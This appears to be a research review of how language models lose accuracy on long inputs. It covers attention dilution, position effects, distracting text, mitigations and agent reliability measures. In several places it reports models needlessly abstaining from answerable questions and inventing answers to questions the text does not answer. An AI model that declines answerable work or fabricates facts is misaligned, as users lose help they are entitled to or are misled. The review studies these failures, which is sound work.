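Eliav's questions with a false premise gave a stranger result. One of them states that the star of Flasb is 500,000 kilometres wide and asks whether that is right. The book gives 412,000, so the model should correct the figure. As the input grew, the models increasingly did neither that nor the obvious wrong thing, which would be to agree. They abstained instead, in these percentages of cases:

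| Model | 2K | 16K | 64K | 128K | 256K | 512K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0 | 14 | 70 | 90 | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15 | 6 | 32 | 22 | 58 | 79 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 35 | 25 |
| Qwen 27B | 1 | 0 | 13 | 36 | – | – |
| Qwen 35B | 4 | 10 | 9 | 15 | – | – |

Models rarely agreed with the false statement at any length. The highest rate for any combination of model, length and format was 8.3% (5 of 60 replies), from Qwen 35B reading Markdown at 128K. Eliav found 19 such replies in the whole experiment.

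As inputs grew longer, the models abstained more often well before they began to miss stated facts. At 64K, Haiku declined to judge 70% of the false statements, although it answered at least 98% of direct questions about facts in the same book. Failure to find the facts therefore probably does not explain most of these abstentions. A user might do better to ask how wide the star is than whether a particular figure is right.

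Many of the errors on stated facts were also abstentions. At 512K in Markdown, Sonnet 5 failed in 20 of its 60 replies to those questions. In about 15 of the 20, it said it had insufficient information, and it gave a wrong answer in only about 5.

Chroma had seen similar behaviour in 2025. In one of the chat histories, a user had attended a gardening workshop and planted tomato saplings six days later. When asked how many days apart these were, Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly replied that the history didn't give the dates. GPT models were more likely to give a confident wrong answer when the text contained passages that almost answered the question. A longer input can therefore lower two models' accuracy equally while making one abstain needlessly and the other hallucinate.

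Developers often add an instruction not to make things up, and this can cause needless abstentions too. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili gave every quiz twice. The second version told the model to reply that something was "not mentioned" if the text neither stated nor implied it, and ended with "Don't make it up." At full length this hardly affected three of the four models, whose scores moved by 3 points or less. GPT-5-mini changed a great deal:

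| GPT-5-mini, % of questions handled correctly | All lengths, without instruction | All lengths, with instruction | 272K, without instruction | 272K, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated facts | 96.4 | 90.3 | 89.0 | 72.0 |
| Inferences | 95.8 | 92.1 | 88.0 | 68.0 |
| Absent facts | 74.1 | 89.8 | 73.0 | 90.0 |

At 272,000 tokens, the instruction prevented 17 invented answers per 100 questions about absent facts. It also lost 17 right answers per 100 questions about stated facts and 20 per 100 questions requiring inference. If 5 questions in 100 have no answer in the text and the rest ask for stated facts, the instruction prevents about one invented answer and loses about 16 right ones. If both kinds of error count equally, the gains match the losses when half of the questions have no answer and the rest ask for stated facts. The tradeoff was better at shorter lengths. Averaged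 over all lengths, the instruction improved the handling of absent facts by about 16 points and lowered accuracy on stated facts by only 6.

### Reasoning over several facts

An inference usually needs several facts, so a model can fail because it missed one of them or because it combined them wrongly. The quiz on Balzac doesn't fully separate these causes, but it shows that inference was harder for some models. At full length, Claude 4.5 Haiku got 68% of the stated facts right but 48% of the inferences, down from an average of 58.5% for inferences over all lengths. GPT-5-mini's inference score fell from an average of 95.8% to 88% at full length. Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed at 98%, and DeepSeek V3.2 fell by less than 2 points, to 92%.

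Those scores come from texts in which all the relevant facts sat together in one paragraph. Real files scatter them. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili therefore also placed ten fact sentences throughout the text in nine arrangements, such as evenly spaced, clustered in the middle, or mostly at the two ends. All these texts were at the model's maximum length. Averaging their published scores over the nine arrangements gives the size of the effect:

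| Model, at maximum length, % right | Stated facts, one paragraph | Stated facts, scattered | Inferences, one paragraph | Inferences, scattered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99 | 81 | 98 | 88 |
| GPT-5-mini | 89 | 72 | 88 | 74 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 68 | 34 | 48 | 18 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 99 | 98 | 92 | 79 |

All four models scored 10 to 30 points lower on making inferences when the facts were scattered. Three of them also scored 17 to 34 points lower on finding stated facts. This supports the paper's main claim that scattering the evidence lowers accuracy, though each score for scattered facts is based on only 90 questions.

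But a wider spread wasn't always worse. GPT-5-mini found all ten facts when they were evenly spaced and none when they were tightly clustered around the middle. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili call this "distributional collapse" and report a p-value of about 0.00001 for the difference between the model's best and worst arrangements. That calculation treats the ten answers as independent, but they all came from a single reply. In the failed quiz, GPT-5-mini also got every inference wrong and handled every absent-fact probe correctly, which is what would happen if it had declined all 30 questions. The same pattern appeared in three other quizzes, all with the instruction not to invent. Giving up on a whole quiz is a serious problem for a user, but it is one failure rather than ten, and it is weak evidence about which arrangement of facts is hardest.

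Later models still lose accuracy on long reasoning tasks. In the GraphWalks test, a model receives a long list of connections between labelled points. In one version it has to follow the connections outwards from a starting point, step by step. Agentpedia, citing Anthropic's system card, reports that Claude Mythos 5 scored 91.1 on this version at 256K tokens and 79.4 at 1 million. Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 85.9 to 68.1. These are F1 scores out of 100, which penalise both missing points and wrongly included ones. As Chroma pointed out in 2025, a longer GraphWalks input also means a larger network to search, which makes the task itself harder, so the drop isn't due to length alone. In a simpler version, the model only has to find the points that lead directly to a given one. Mythos 5 scored 97.5 on that at 1 million tokens, so its difficulty at this length was mainly with carrying out many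 steps rather than finding a single connection.

Two tests on real documents show what current models can do, but not where a decline begins, because neither reports scores by input length. The first, AA-LCR, asks questions that require combining information from several documents, such as by comparing figures from different company reports. When Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced the test, the best score was 69.3%, from OpenAI's o3, and the worst was 14.0%. By mid-November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-LCR v1.1* listed Kimi K3 first with 88.7% and Step 5 Preview second with 88.3%. The original test had 100 questions. If the new version has about as many, the standard error is around 3 points, and the gap between the top two models is too small to show which is better. The documents total only 10,000 to 100,000 tokens, a tenth or less of what many current models accept.

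The second test, Artificial Analysis' *MLCR-AA*, has models answer questions about long, fragmented medical records, the kind of work people do when they review insurance claims. A reply passes only if it is complete and makes no claim that contradicts the record. In late November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest pass rate, 43.9%. A closer look at two other models shows how differently they fail:

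- Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave a complete reply 64.8% of the time, more often than any other model, but only 41.7% of its replies passed. About 23 replies in 100 were therefore complete and still contradicted the record somewhere.
- GPT-6.2 Sol contradicted the record in only 1.1% of its replies. It wasn't among the top three for passes, so its pass rate was at most 41.7%, and at least 57% of its replies must have left something out.

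As with Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Argon on closed-book questions, the model that included more also got more wrong. Someone reviewing a claim would need to check GPT-6.2 Sol's replies against the record, mainly for omissions. Sonnet's replies would also need checking line by line.

### Following many instructions

Long inputs often contain more instructions as well as more facts. In a separate experiment, Eliav asked the same five models to write a short essay that followed 10 to 160 rules, such as a word count, a fixed closing sentence and a list of forbidden words. Claude Sonnet 5 followed every rule in 93.8% of its essays when there were 10 rules, in 23.8% when there were 40, and in none when there were 80. No model followed all 80 rules in more than 2% of its essays.

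Some of that fall is expected, because more rules mean more chances to break one. If Sonnet had followed each rule as reliably with 40 rules as with 10, it would have produced a perfect essay about 77% of the time (0.938 to the fourth power). It did so only 23.8% of the time, so it also became less reliable at following individual rules. These prompts were far shorter than the invented book, so a model can start to fail long before its context window is full if the task is demanding enough.

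### Inventing a missing fact

Eliav asked 5,760 questions about facts that were absent from the input and found no fabrications from any model at any length, even though the models' ability to find stated facts fell as low as 38.3%. Eliav notes that a model that refused every question would get the same result, but refusal can't explain the zeros up to 64K, where the models answered almost every question about stated facts. The zeros are less impressive at the greatest lengths, where Sonnet 5 and Haiku often abstained anyway.

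Ebrahimzadeh and Salili found plenty of inventions, but not many more in longer texts. Without the instruction against making things up, the models invented answers to these percentages of the absent-fact probes:

| Model | Average over all lengths | At maximum length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.5 | 14 |
| GPT-5-mini | 25.9 | 27 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16.8 | 22 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13.3 | 16 |

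Haiku, which took part in both experiments, invented nothing about the imaginary star systems but invented answers to about one in six of the probes about Balzac's characters. One reason may be that the Balzac prompt told models to give the most logical answer if the text didn't state one, which invites a guess. The questions probably differed in difficulty too. Every star system in Eliav's book has the same set of attributes, so a question about a missing attribute may have had no similar detail nearby that a model could give by mistake. In Roig's leases, by contrast, one tenant's contract may lack a pet deposit that another's includes, and a model can copy the deposit from the wrong contract.

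These differences could also explain why Roig found a rise with length while the other two experiments showed little or none. The lengths tested matter too, since most of Roig's rise came after 128K tokens, and only four of the models in the other two experiments were tested on inputs longer than about 175,000 tokens. A fair test would give the same models the same probes and add only irrelevant text, as Chroma did for stated facts.

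The late-2026 scores don't settle whether the newest models invent more details when inputs are longer. The questions in MRCR, GraphWalks and AA-LCR have answers in the text. MLCR-AA penalises claims that contradict the medical record, so it might miss an invented detail about something the record doesn't mention.

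## Why would a longer input cause more errors?

Extra text causes the most errors when it resembles the question or the answer. Unrelated text often has little effect when a model only has to find a stated fact, although the best evidence for this comes from small models and inputs of at most 32,000 tokens. It may harm reasoning more, but the main experiments on this have flaws. Many of the studies used small or older open-weight models, partly because measuring a model's attention requires access to its internals. Their results are therefore weaker evidence about the leading closed models of late 2026.

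### Diluted attention

Language models use a mechanism called attention to draw on earlier text. As a model writes a token, it gives every earlier token a relevance score. A function called softmax then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. The weight of a token with score *s* is e^*s* divided by the sum of the same quantity over all the tokens, where e is about 2.718. The model combines information from the tokens in proportion to these weights.

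Because the weights add up to 1, each added token reduces the weight left for the others. Suppose one relevant token scores 10 and *n* irrelevant tokens each score 0. The relevant token's weight is then e^10/(e^10 + *n*), where e^10 is about 22,026.

| Irrelevant tokens | Weight of the relevant token |
|---|---|
| 32,000 | 0.41 |
| 128,000 | 0.15 |
| 200,000 | 0.10 |

Text similar to the relevant text dilutes attention much faster than irrelevant text does. Ten tokens that score 9 take as much weight as about 81,000 irrelevant ones, because e^9 is about 8,103. Adding those ten tokens to the 32,000-token case lowers the relevant token's weight from 0.41 to 0.16.

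Real models may not follow these numbers. Each layer of a model has many attention "heads" with their own scores, and a head that finds the fact can pass it on to later layers. The lead of 10 also isn't fixed. If the relevant token's lead grew with the input as 2 ln *n*, its weight would be *n*/(*n* + 1), which stays close to 1 as the input grows. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) discusses a correction of this kind, which multiplies the scores by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the length.

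Unlike in the toy case, irrelevant tokens don't share the weight equally. When no token is useful to a head, its weight still has to go somewhere, and it usually goes to the first token. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026) cites a 15-billion-parameter model that put 46.7% of its attention there. A small design change that lets a head output nothing cut this to 4.8%. Some newer models also use softmax in only some of their layers. In Kimi K3, 69 of the 93 layers instead keep a running record that stays the same size however long the input is.

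If the number of tokens alone caused the errors, adding neutral text should lower accuracy. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026) tested this on five open models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. Each had to find a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" among random words, random numbers or one repeated sentence. Four of the models were right at least 97% of the time with up to 4,000 tokens of this filler, and one of them was still right at least 96% of the time at 32,000. The fifth fell to 91% at 2,048. This is evidence against the idea that extra tokens alone cause the errors at these lengths, but most of the rise in fabrication that Roig measured came after 128,000 tokens.

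Attention predicted which answers would fail. Across 126,473 trials, the share of attention on the evidence explained 35% to 58% of the variation in how much probability the right answer lost, depending on the model, while length explained 2% to 8%. In one model, the losses stayed near zero until the evidence's share fell to about 0.35, and then rose steeply. Liu didn't test whether changing the attention changed accuracy, so low attention could be a result of the failure rather than its cause.

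Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, intervened by adjusting the softmax in Llama 3.1 8B so that the highest-scoring tokens got a larger share of attention, and accuracy fell. They suggest that the change disrupted the model, which had learned to work with the original setting. That explanation is plausible, so the experiment doesn't settle whether dilution causes errors.

### Position in the input

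*Lost in the Middle* (2023) found that models used information best when it was at the very beginning or end of the input. Accuracy plotted against position made a U shape. For GPT-3.5, moving the relevant document to the middle could lower accuracy by more than 20 percentage points.

The effect is much smaller in newer models. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) used the same design, with 20 documents, one of which held the answer. In English, the gap between the best and worst of five positions was 2.1 points for GPT-5.2 and 6.8 for the small Qwen3-1.7B. With 500 questions at each position, 2.1 points is only about 10 questions. Most models still showed a faint U-shaped curve, and the curves were flatter when models reasoned before answering. However, the other 19 documents were chosen at random, which makes the right one easier to spot than it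 would be among search results that are related to the question but don't answer it.

Results for longer inputs are more mixed. In the quiz on Balzac, Ebrahimzadeh and Salili found that accuracy on stated facts barely changed with the facts' position for Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2. Claude 4.5 Haiku's accuracy followed a clear U shape, with only about half of its inferences right when the facts were in the middle. GPT-5-mini's accuracy on stated facts dropped to about 80% at the exact midpoint. On questions about computer code, *Robustness and Reasoning Fidelity of Large Language Models* (2026) found that most models did better with information near the end of the input, with no dip in the middle. *Mixing Matters* (2026) reports that rearranging the prompt can change the effect of position as much as switching to another model family.

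One possible cause is the way models represent word order. Attention compares the content of tokens, so on its own it couldn't distinguish "the dog bit the man" from "the man bit the dog". Designers therefore add a position encoding. In the common rotary version, the model rotates each token's internal vector by an angle that depends on its position, so the score between two tokens also reflects the distance between them. Models get little training on the angles for long distances, because few documents reach 128,000 tokens, or about 96,000 words. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) also points out that an attention head can fail to distinguish two distant positions, which makes a distracting passage hard to tell from the evidence.

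Changes to encodings and training both help, which supports this account. *Found in the Middle* (2024) adjusted the position encoding of existing models and narrowed the gap between positions by about 2% to 4%. In *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026), further training on long texts reduced the middle weakness of Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B. *Lost in the Middle* (2025), which shares its main title with the 2023 study, attributes the U shape to the training tasks. Tasks that required recalling distant information made models favor the beginning, tasks that required recent information made them favor the end, and a mixture made them favor both.

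Position can't explain every drop in accuracy on longer inputs. Chroma tested its planted sentence at 11 depths and found no notable difference between them, yet accuracy in the same test fell as the input grew.

### Text that competes with the answer

To measure the effect of misleading text separately from length, Gao and colleagues kept the input at 128,000 tokens and changed only its content. Each input had one passage with the answer. The rest was filler, made up of harmless passages and "hard" ones, which were on the right topic but didn't contain the answer. They raised the hard passages' share of the filler from 0% to 100%. Much of the loss of accuracy came as the share rose from 0% to 10%. For Qwen2.5-7B on one set of questions, that increase accounted for 58% of the total loss.

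Attention scores from Llama 3.1 8B suggest why. The passage with the answer scored about 7 to 10 higher than a repeated filler sentence, close to the lead in the toy case, but only 2 to 3 higher than the hard passages. On average, a hard token therefore received as much attention as about 340 tokens of the repeated sentence. When a tenth of the filler was hard, that tenth received about 97% of the attention that went to filler.

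Liu found an even larger effect, but it is harder to interpret. Filling the input with sentences like the one about the river lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B to between 11% and 21% at lengths of 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. Some of these sentences gave a different code for the same river, and at 32,000 tokens there were about 50 such contradictions on average. The text doesn't show which code is right, so a model that gives one of the other codes has hardly misread it. In inputs of up to 2,048 tokens without a contradiction, models were right 97% to 100% of the time despite the similar sentences. The result is more a warning about files with several versions of the same fact, like the baker's lease and its amendment, than about similar text in general.

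In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026), Zhang, Huang and colleagues put a school maths problem in the middle or at the end of an input and varied the filler text. When the filler was 64,000 tokens of other solved problems, Xiaomi's MiMo-v2-Flash solved 96% of the problems at the end and 8% of those in the middle. When the filler was encyclopedia and news text, it did 2 percentage points better in the middle than at the end. In the first five models they tested, 76% of the wrong answers to middle problems matched the answer to one of the filler problems, compared with 22% at the end. The models often seem to have solved the wrong problem rather than made an arithmetic mistake.

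Four newer models did better when the filler was solved problems, and three of them scored within 4 points of their end-position accuracy at 64,000 tokens. But when the filler was unsolved problems, all four lost between 16 and 56 points in the middle. Even with neutral text, Qwen 2.5 7B lost 4 points in the middle at 8,000 tokens and 30 at 64,000. Each condition used only 50 problems, so small differences mean little, but a drop from 96% to 8% can't be chance.

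### Length by itself

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, argue that a longer input hurts performance even if a model finds all the information it needs. They put the evidence at the start of the input, the question at the end and filler between them. With 30,000 tokens of filler, Llama 3.1 8B could still copy out the evidence and question exactly for 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge questions, but its accuracy on them fell by 24.2%. The copying was a separate task, so the model could still have overlooked some of the evidence when answering.

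They then replaced the filler with blank spaces, and finally hid it from the model's attention altogether. In this last condition the model could attend to the same words as in the short version, but the question's position numbers were 30,000 higher. Accuracy still fell:

| Task, % correct | Llama 3.1 8B, no filler | Llama 3.1 8B, 30,000 hidden tokens | Mistral 7B, no filler | Mistral 7B, 30,000 hidden tokens |
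|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding 3 of 50 listed numbers | 97.0 | 47.0 | 66.0 | 32.0 |
| School maths | 86.1 | 66.5 | 64.5 | 49.4 |
| General knowledge | 62.8 | 41.7 | 53.8 | 42.0 |
| Programming | 57.3 | 7.3 | 34.8 | 26.9 |

Blank spaces affected larger closed models less. At 30,000 tokens, GPT-4o lost 7 points in school maths and 1 in general knowledge, while Gemini 2.0 gained 6 points in maths. But a Claude model's score in general knowledge fell from 82.2% to 14.6%. Guessing on these four-option questions would score about 25%, so the model had probably stopped answering in the expected form.

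Liu disputes that hidden text is a fair test of length, because hiding it leaves a gap in the position numbers that never occurs in training. In Liu's search task, one model's accuracy at 32,000 tokens was 46 points lower with the filler hidden than with the same filler visible. Blank spaces are also unusual input, and at 4,096 tokens they lowered the model's general-knowledge score from 59.1% to 36.0%, compared with 57.5% for ordinary neutral text. This weakens the case that length alone causes errors, but Liu didn't test visible neutral text on these questions beyond about 4,000 tokens, so its effect on reasoning at 30,000 tokens is still uncertain.

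A further experiment by Gao and colleagues suggests that length may matter. They shortened 131,000-token inputs in two ways, removing either only hard passages or only random Wikipedia passages. The second method left about 26,000 tokens of hard passages in place throughout. As the inputs shrank to 47,000 tokens, accuracy improved by about the same amount either way. If random passages attracted as little attention as the repeated sentence, removing them should hardly have helped. Either ordinary Wikipedia text draws more attention than a repeated sentence does, or length itself reduces accuracy.

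### Long conversations

In a conversation, earlier errors stay in the input. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Shadows in the Attention*, imitated this with six open models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. They asked the models questions designed to elicit popular misconceptions, first with no added text and then in 15 more rounds, adding one snippet each round. One series used relevant snippets that contained a few subtle errors. The other used unrelated snippets, which Wei and colleagues describe as misleading in one place and factual in another.

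The reported hallucination rates rose in both series. With relevant snippets, Llama 3.2 1B went from about 78% of answers to 90%, and Llama 3 8B from 90% to 94%. With unrelated snippets, Qwen2.5 7B went from 94% after the first snippet to 100% after the fifth. The rates were very high from the start, partly because the grading was strict. A program counted an answer as a hallucination if it failed any of three checks. One check failed any answer with a name or number that the reference answers lacked, so a correct answer with an extra detail could count as a hallucination. The published rates are all multiples of 2%, which suggests that the test used about 50 questions, so a rise of 4 points may be only two answers.

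The software may also have scored the answers incorrectly. From the seventh round on, three different models have the same average similarity to the reference answers, to four decimal places. That is very unlikely if the software compared three different sets of answers. It could happen if the software also read the accumulated snippets, which were the same for every model, and cut the text off before it reached the answers. If so, the rising rates are weak evidence about the models.

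Even with sound scoring, the experiment couldn't separate the effect of misleading content from the effect of length, because each round added both. Separating them would require another series that added the same amount of accurate or neutral text. The experiments with fixed evidence make content the more likely cause, particularly when an earlier message contradicts the correct answer.

### Long outputs

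Errors in long answers are a separate question, because an answer can be long even when the input is short. In long summaries of long documents, hallucinations tend to be more common towards the end. The model's own words join its context as it writes, but a 500-word summary adds less than 1% to a document of 100,000 tokens, so dilution by those extra tokens can hardly explain the increase.

In *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025) studied a similar pattern in models that describe images. Using 500 photographs and three models, they confirmed that invented objects tend to come late in a description. When they cropped each photograph to about a third of its area, the invented objects came earlier. The same happened when they put two sentences about the photograph in the prompt and asked for other details.

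Zheng and colleagues propose that a model first describes what it can recognise, then runs out of material but keeps writing to make the description seem complete. What it adds must also fit the earlier text without repeating it. When they gave the models five different prompts for each photograph, about 70% of the invented objects, counting repeats, appeared in more than one description. This suggests that the context matters more than the number of words written so far. But they measured where the inventions occurred, not whether shorter descriptions contained fewer of them, so length could still contribute. Summaries may go wrong in a similar way once a model has covered the main points, though this study tested only images.

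### Do shorter inputs help?

The simplest way to shorten an input is to cut part of it, but that can remove the answer. *LooGLE v2* (2025) tested this on real documents by keeping the beginning and end and cutting the middle. Llama 3.1 8B scored 16.04 with 16,000 tokens kept and 24.16 with 128,000. The longer input led to a higher score despite any dilution, because it contained evidence that had been cut from the shorter one. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) similarly points out that models can still use the middle of a text even if they use it poorly.

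Retrieving only the relevant passages should reduce errors. In Chroma's test on chat histories, models did much better when given only the relevant parts, but someone had picked those out in advance. A real search also returns distractors, which are passages that seem relevant but aren't. Gao and colleagues found that removing distractors was clearly better than removing random passages only when almost no distractors were left, so they recommend a more precise search over a broad one followed by filtering. But a precise search can miss a relevant passage that uses different words from the question.

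Quoting the evidence before answering lets the model make the selection. Du and colleagues had a model copy out the relevant text, then solve the problem in a new prompt that contained only the copied text and the question. With about 26,000 tokens of filler, this raised Mistral 7B's score in school maths from 35.5% to 66.7%. It also raised the score from 70.6% to 76.2% when there was no filler at all, so shortening the input doesn't account for the whole gain. GPT-4o gained less on two sets of questions about documents:

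| GPT-4o, % correct | Direct answer | Quote first, then answer |
|---|---|---|
| Easier set, 32K tokens | 87.8 | 88.6 |
| Easier set, 128K tokens | 88.2 | 88.2 |
| Harder set, 32K tokens | 68.4 | 72.4 |
| Harder set, 128K tokens | 63.2 | 65.4 |

The method works only if the model finds the evidence, since the final answer can't use anything the model failed to quote. Du and colleagues didn't report results for the small open models on these document questions, because failing to find the evidence made those models score worse with the method than without it.

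Summarizing old parts of a conversation keeps more of the general meaning than deleting them, but none of these experiments measured whether it improves answers. The model writes the summary before the next question is asked, so a summary of the baker's lease might keep the rent and drop the notice period. Summaries can also add errors, as Vectara's tests showed. If the summary replaces the original, the model can no longer check one against the other.

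Repeating the question at the end of a long input can raise accuracy, even though it doesn't shorten the input. When Zhang and colleagues added a second copy of the maths problem after the filler at 64,000 tokens, MiMo-v2-Flash's accuracy rose from 8% to 96%. Qwen 2.5 7B's rose from 0% to 84%, still 10 points below its score when the problem appeared only at the end. Zhang and colleagues caution against treating repetition as a practical fix, and people who already put the question after the document would gain little from it.

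## How can reliability be measured separately from capability?

Evaluators can measure reliability by giving an agent the same task several times and recording whether the result changes. Suppose an online shop tests two agents on refund requests, and both get 80% right. One has an 80% chance of success on every request, while the other always succeeds on the same 80% of requests and always fails on the rest. The shop can't tell them apart if it tries each request only once.

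pass@k measures capability as the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k measures reliability as the chance that all *k* succeed. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then pass@k is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* and pass^k is *p*^*k*. A third measure, outcome consistency, is (2*p* − 1)². It is 1 for a task that the agent always or never completes, and 0 for one that it completes half the time. The evaluator averages each measure over all the tasks.

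| | Erratic agent | Steady agent |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| pass@5 | 0.9997 | 0.80 |
| pass^5 | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.36 | 1 |

The steady agent is suited to unattended work because the shop can learn which requests the agent gets wrong, such as those involving gift cards, and send them to an employee. The erratic agent would refund one customer and refuse another with an identical claim.

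But the erratic agent would be the better choice for writing software that the shop can test, because five of its drafts would almost always include one that works. The steady agent would fail all five times on a fifth of the jobs. Even without a test, the shop could take the most common of five answers. The erratic agent would then be right about 94% of the time, while the steady agent would stay at 80%.

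### When a checker can discard failures

pass@k is enough when a dependable checker can throw away the failed attempts. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. It was the product of work with Claude and ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). It doesn't matter how many attempts failed first, because Lean rejects any proof with a faulty step. People still have to confirm that the statement in Lean really is the Riemann hypothesis, but that is much less work than reading the proof.

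The checker has to be very good if successes are rare. Suppose a model solves a problem in 1% of its attempts and keeps trying until the checker accepts one. If the checker accepts every right answer and a share *f* of the wrong ones, the accepted answer is right with probability

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

If the checker never accepts a wrong answer (*f* = 0), the accepted answer is always right, but if it accepts one wrong answer in a hundred, the accepted answer is right only about half the time.

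Most factual questions have no such checker. If a model gives five different dates for a stranger's birthday, nothing in the answers shows which is right. Looking the date up in a reliable record would settle it, but would also make the model unnecessary. A program that guessed every day of the year in turn would reach the right date within 366 attempts, but it would be useless because nothing would show which guess was right.

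A second copy of the same model isn't a dependable checker. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) cites experiments in which agents running on the same model often failed together. Multiplying their individual failure rates would treat the failures as independent and greatly underestimate how often both agents fail.

### The Princeton measures

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton, who objected to judging agents by accuracy alone, propose twelve measures of reliability in a 2026 ICML conference paper. The measures cover four dimensions: consistency, predictability, robustness and safety. Every score runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

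| Dimension | How the score is worked out |
|---|---|
| Consistency | The average of three parts: outcome consistency, similarity of the agent's actions between runs, and steadiness of its costs |
| Predictability | 1 − the average of (*c* − *y*)², where *c* is the agent's stated confidence and *y* is 1 for success and 0 for failure |
| Robustness | Accuracy under changed conditions divided by normal accuracy, with a maximum of 1, averaged over three kinds of change |
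| Safety | 1 − the chance of breaking a rule × the average severity when that happens |

Rabanser and colleagues calculate an agent's overall reliability score as the average of its consistency, predictability and robustness. They treat safety as a separate requirement because an average can hide rare disasters. An agent that commits a minor violation (severity 0.25) in 4% of its tasks has a safety score of 0.99, and so does one that commits a violation of the highest severity (1.0) in 1% of its tasks. Including this score in the average would usually raise both agents' overall reliability scores.

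Predictability combines two properties that the group also reports separately, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches results, so an agent that states 80% confidence should succeed 80% of the time. To score it, the evaluator sorts tasks into bins by stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and subtracts the weighted average gap from 1. Discrimination is how well confidence separates successes from failures, measured as the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties usually counting as half.

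An agent can do well on calibration and badly on discrimination. If it states 80% confidence on every task and gets 80% right, its calibration is perfect, but its discrimination is 0.5, the same as guessing. The shop would know that a fifth of the decisions were wrong, but not which ones. With good discrimination, it could let the agent handle the most confident half and send the rest to a person, even if the stated percentages were inaccurate.

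### How the group tested 15 models

The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with release dates from March 2024 to May 2026. Each worked as an agent on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, files and several steps of reasoning, and people typically get more than 90% of such questions right. In τ-bench, the agent handles airline customer service by talking to a simulated customer and changing a database of bookings. A task counts as a success only if the database ends up in the correct state. An audit had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, such as wrong answers in the key, so Rabanser and colleagues used the other 26.

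Every agent attempted each task five times. The group then changed the conditions in three ways:

- GPT-4o rewrote each instruction five times in the style of a hurried user, with typos and phrases such as "latest census pls".
- The software made tool calls fail at random, for example by timing out.
- Tools returned the same information in a different format, such as "2:00 PM" instead of "14:00:00".

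After finishing a task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o read the records of the runs and judged whether the agent had broken any rules, and how badly.

### What they found

Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only slightly. Reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. The researchers suggest that τ-bench's airline tasks leave less room for variation because only a few sequences of actions make sense.

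Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a live dashboard, still listed 15 agents in late November 2026. Its newest models are GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, so nobody has yet published these measures for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

**Consistency.** Agents often failed at tasks they had completed on another run. Outcome consistency on the dashboard ranges from 0.55 to 0.87. With five runs, a task scores 1 if all the results agree, 0.36 if they split four to one, and 0.04 if they split three to two. A score of 0.87 means that results were mixed on between 14% and 20% of the tasks, and a score of 0.55 means they were mixed on between 47% and 70%. The best agents are closer to the steady agent than to the erratic one, but users would still see many tasks succeed on one run and fail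 on another.

Agents also tended to choose the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order, and their costs varied. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to approach a task.

In the predictability category, calibration improved noticeably, especially in Claude models. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but stayed flat or got worse on GAIA. The most accurate agent on the dashboard, at 80%, has a discrimination score of 0.54, so its confidence hardly helps to identify its mistakes.

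Rabanser and colleagues suggest that developers have become better at training models not to be overconfident. Rising accuracy could also explain part of the improvement. Suppose an agent always states 90% confidence. If it gets 50% of tasks right, its calibration score is 0.60. If a later version gets 80% right with the same stated confidence, the score rises to 0.90, although the agent is no better at recognising its own errors. Discrimination would stay at 0.5, which resembles the pattern on GAIA.

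Most agents coped well with failing tools and changed formats, but some became much less accurate when their instructions were reworded. The dashboard's robustness scores for reworded instructions range from 0.76 to 0.96. With a score of 0.76, an agent that normally gets 80% right would get about 61%.

The good results with failing tools are less impressive than they look, because the agent would have seen few of the failures. The software triggered a fault in 20% of calls, but in the published pseudocode it then retried the call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery. The agent would see a failure only if all three retries failed, which works out at 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 2% of calls. The rewritten instructions also weren't always equivalent to the originals. One original asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands,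 and one rewrite asks about Paris, which saves the agent two steps. A rewrite that accidentally dropped a detail would have the opposite effect and make the agent look more fragile than it is.

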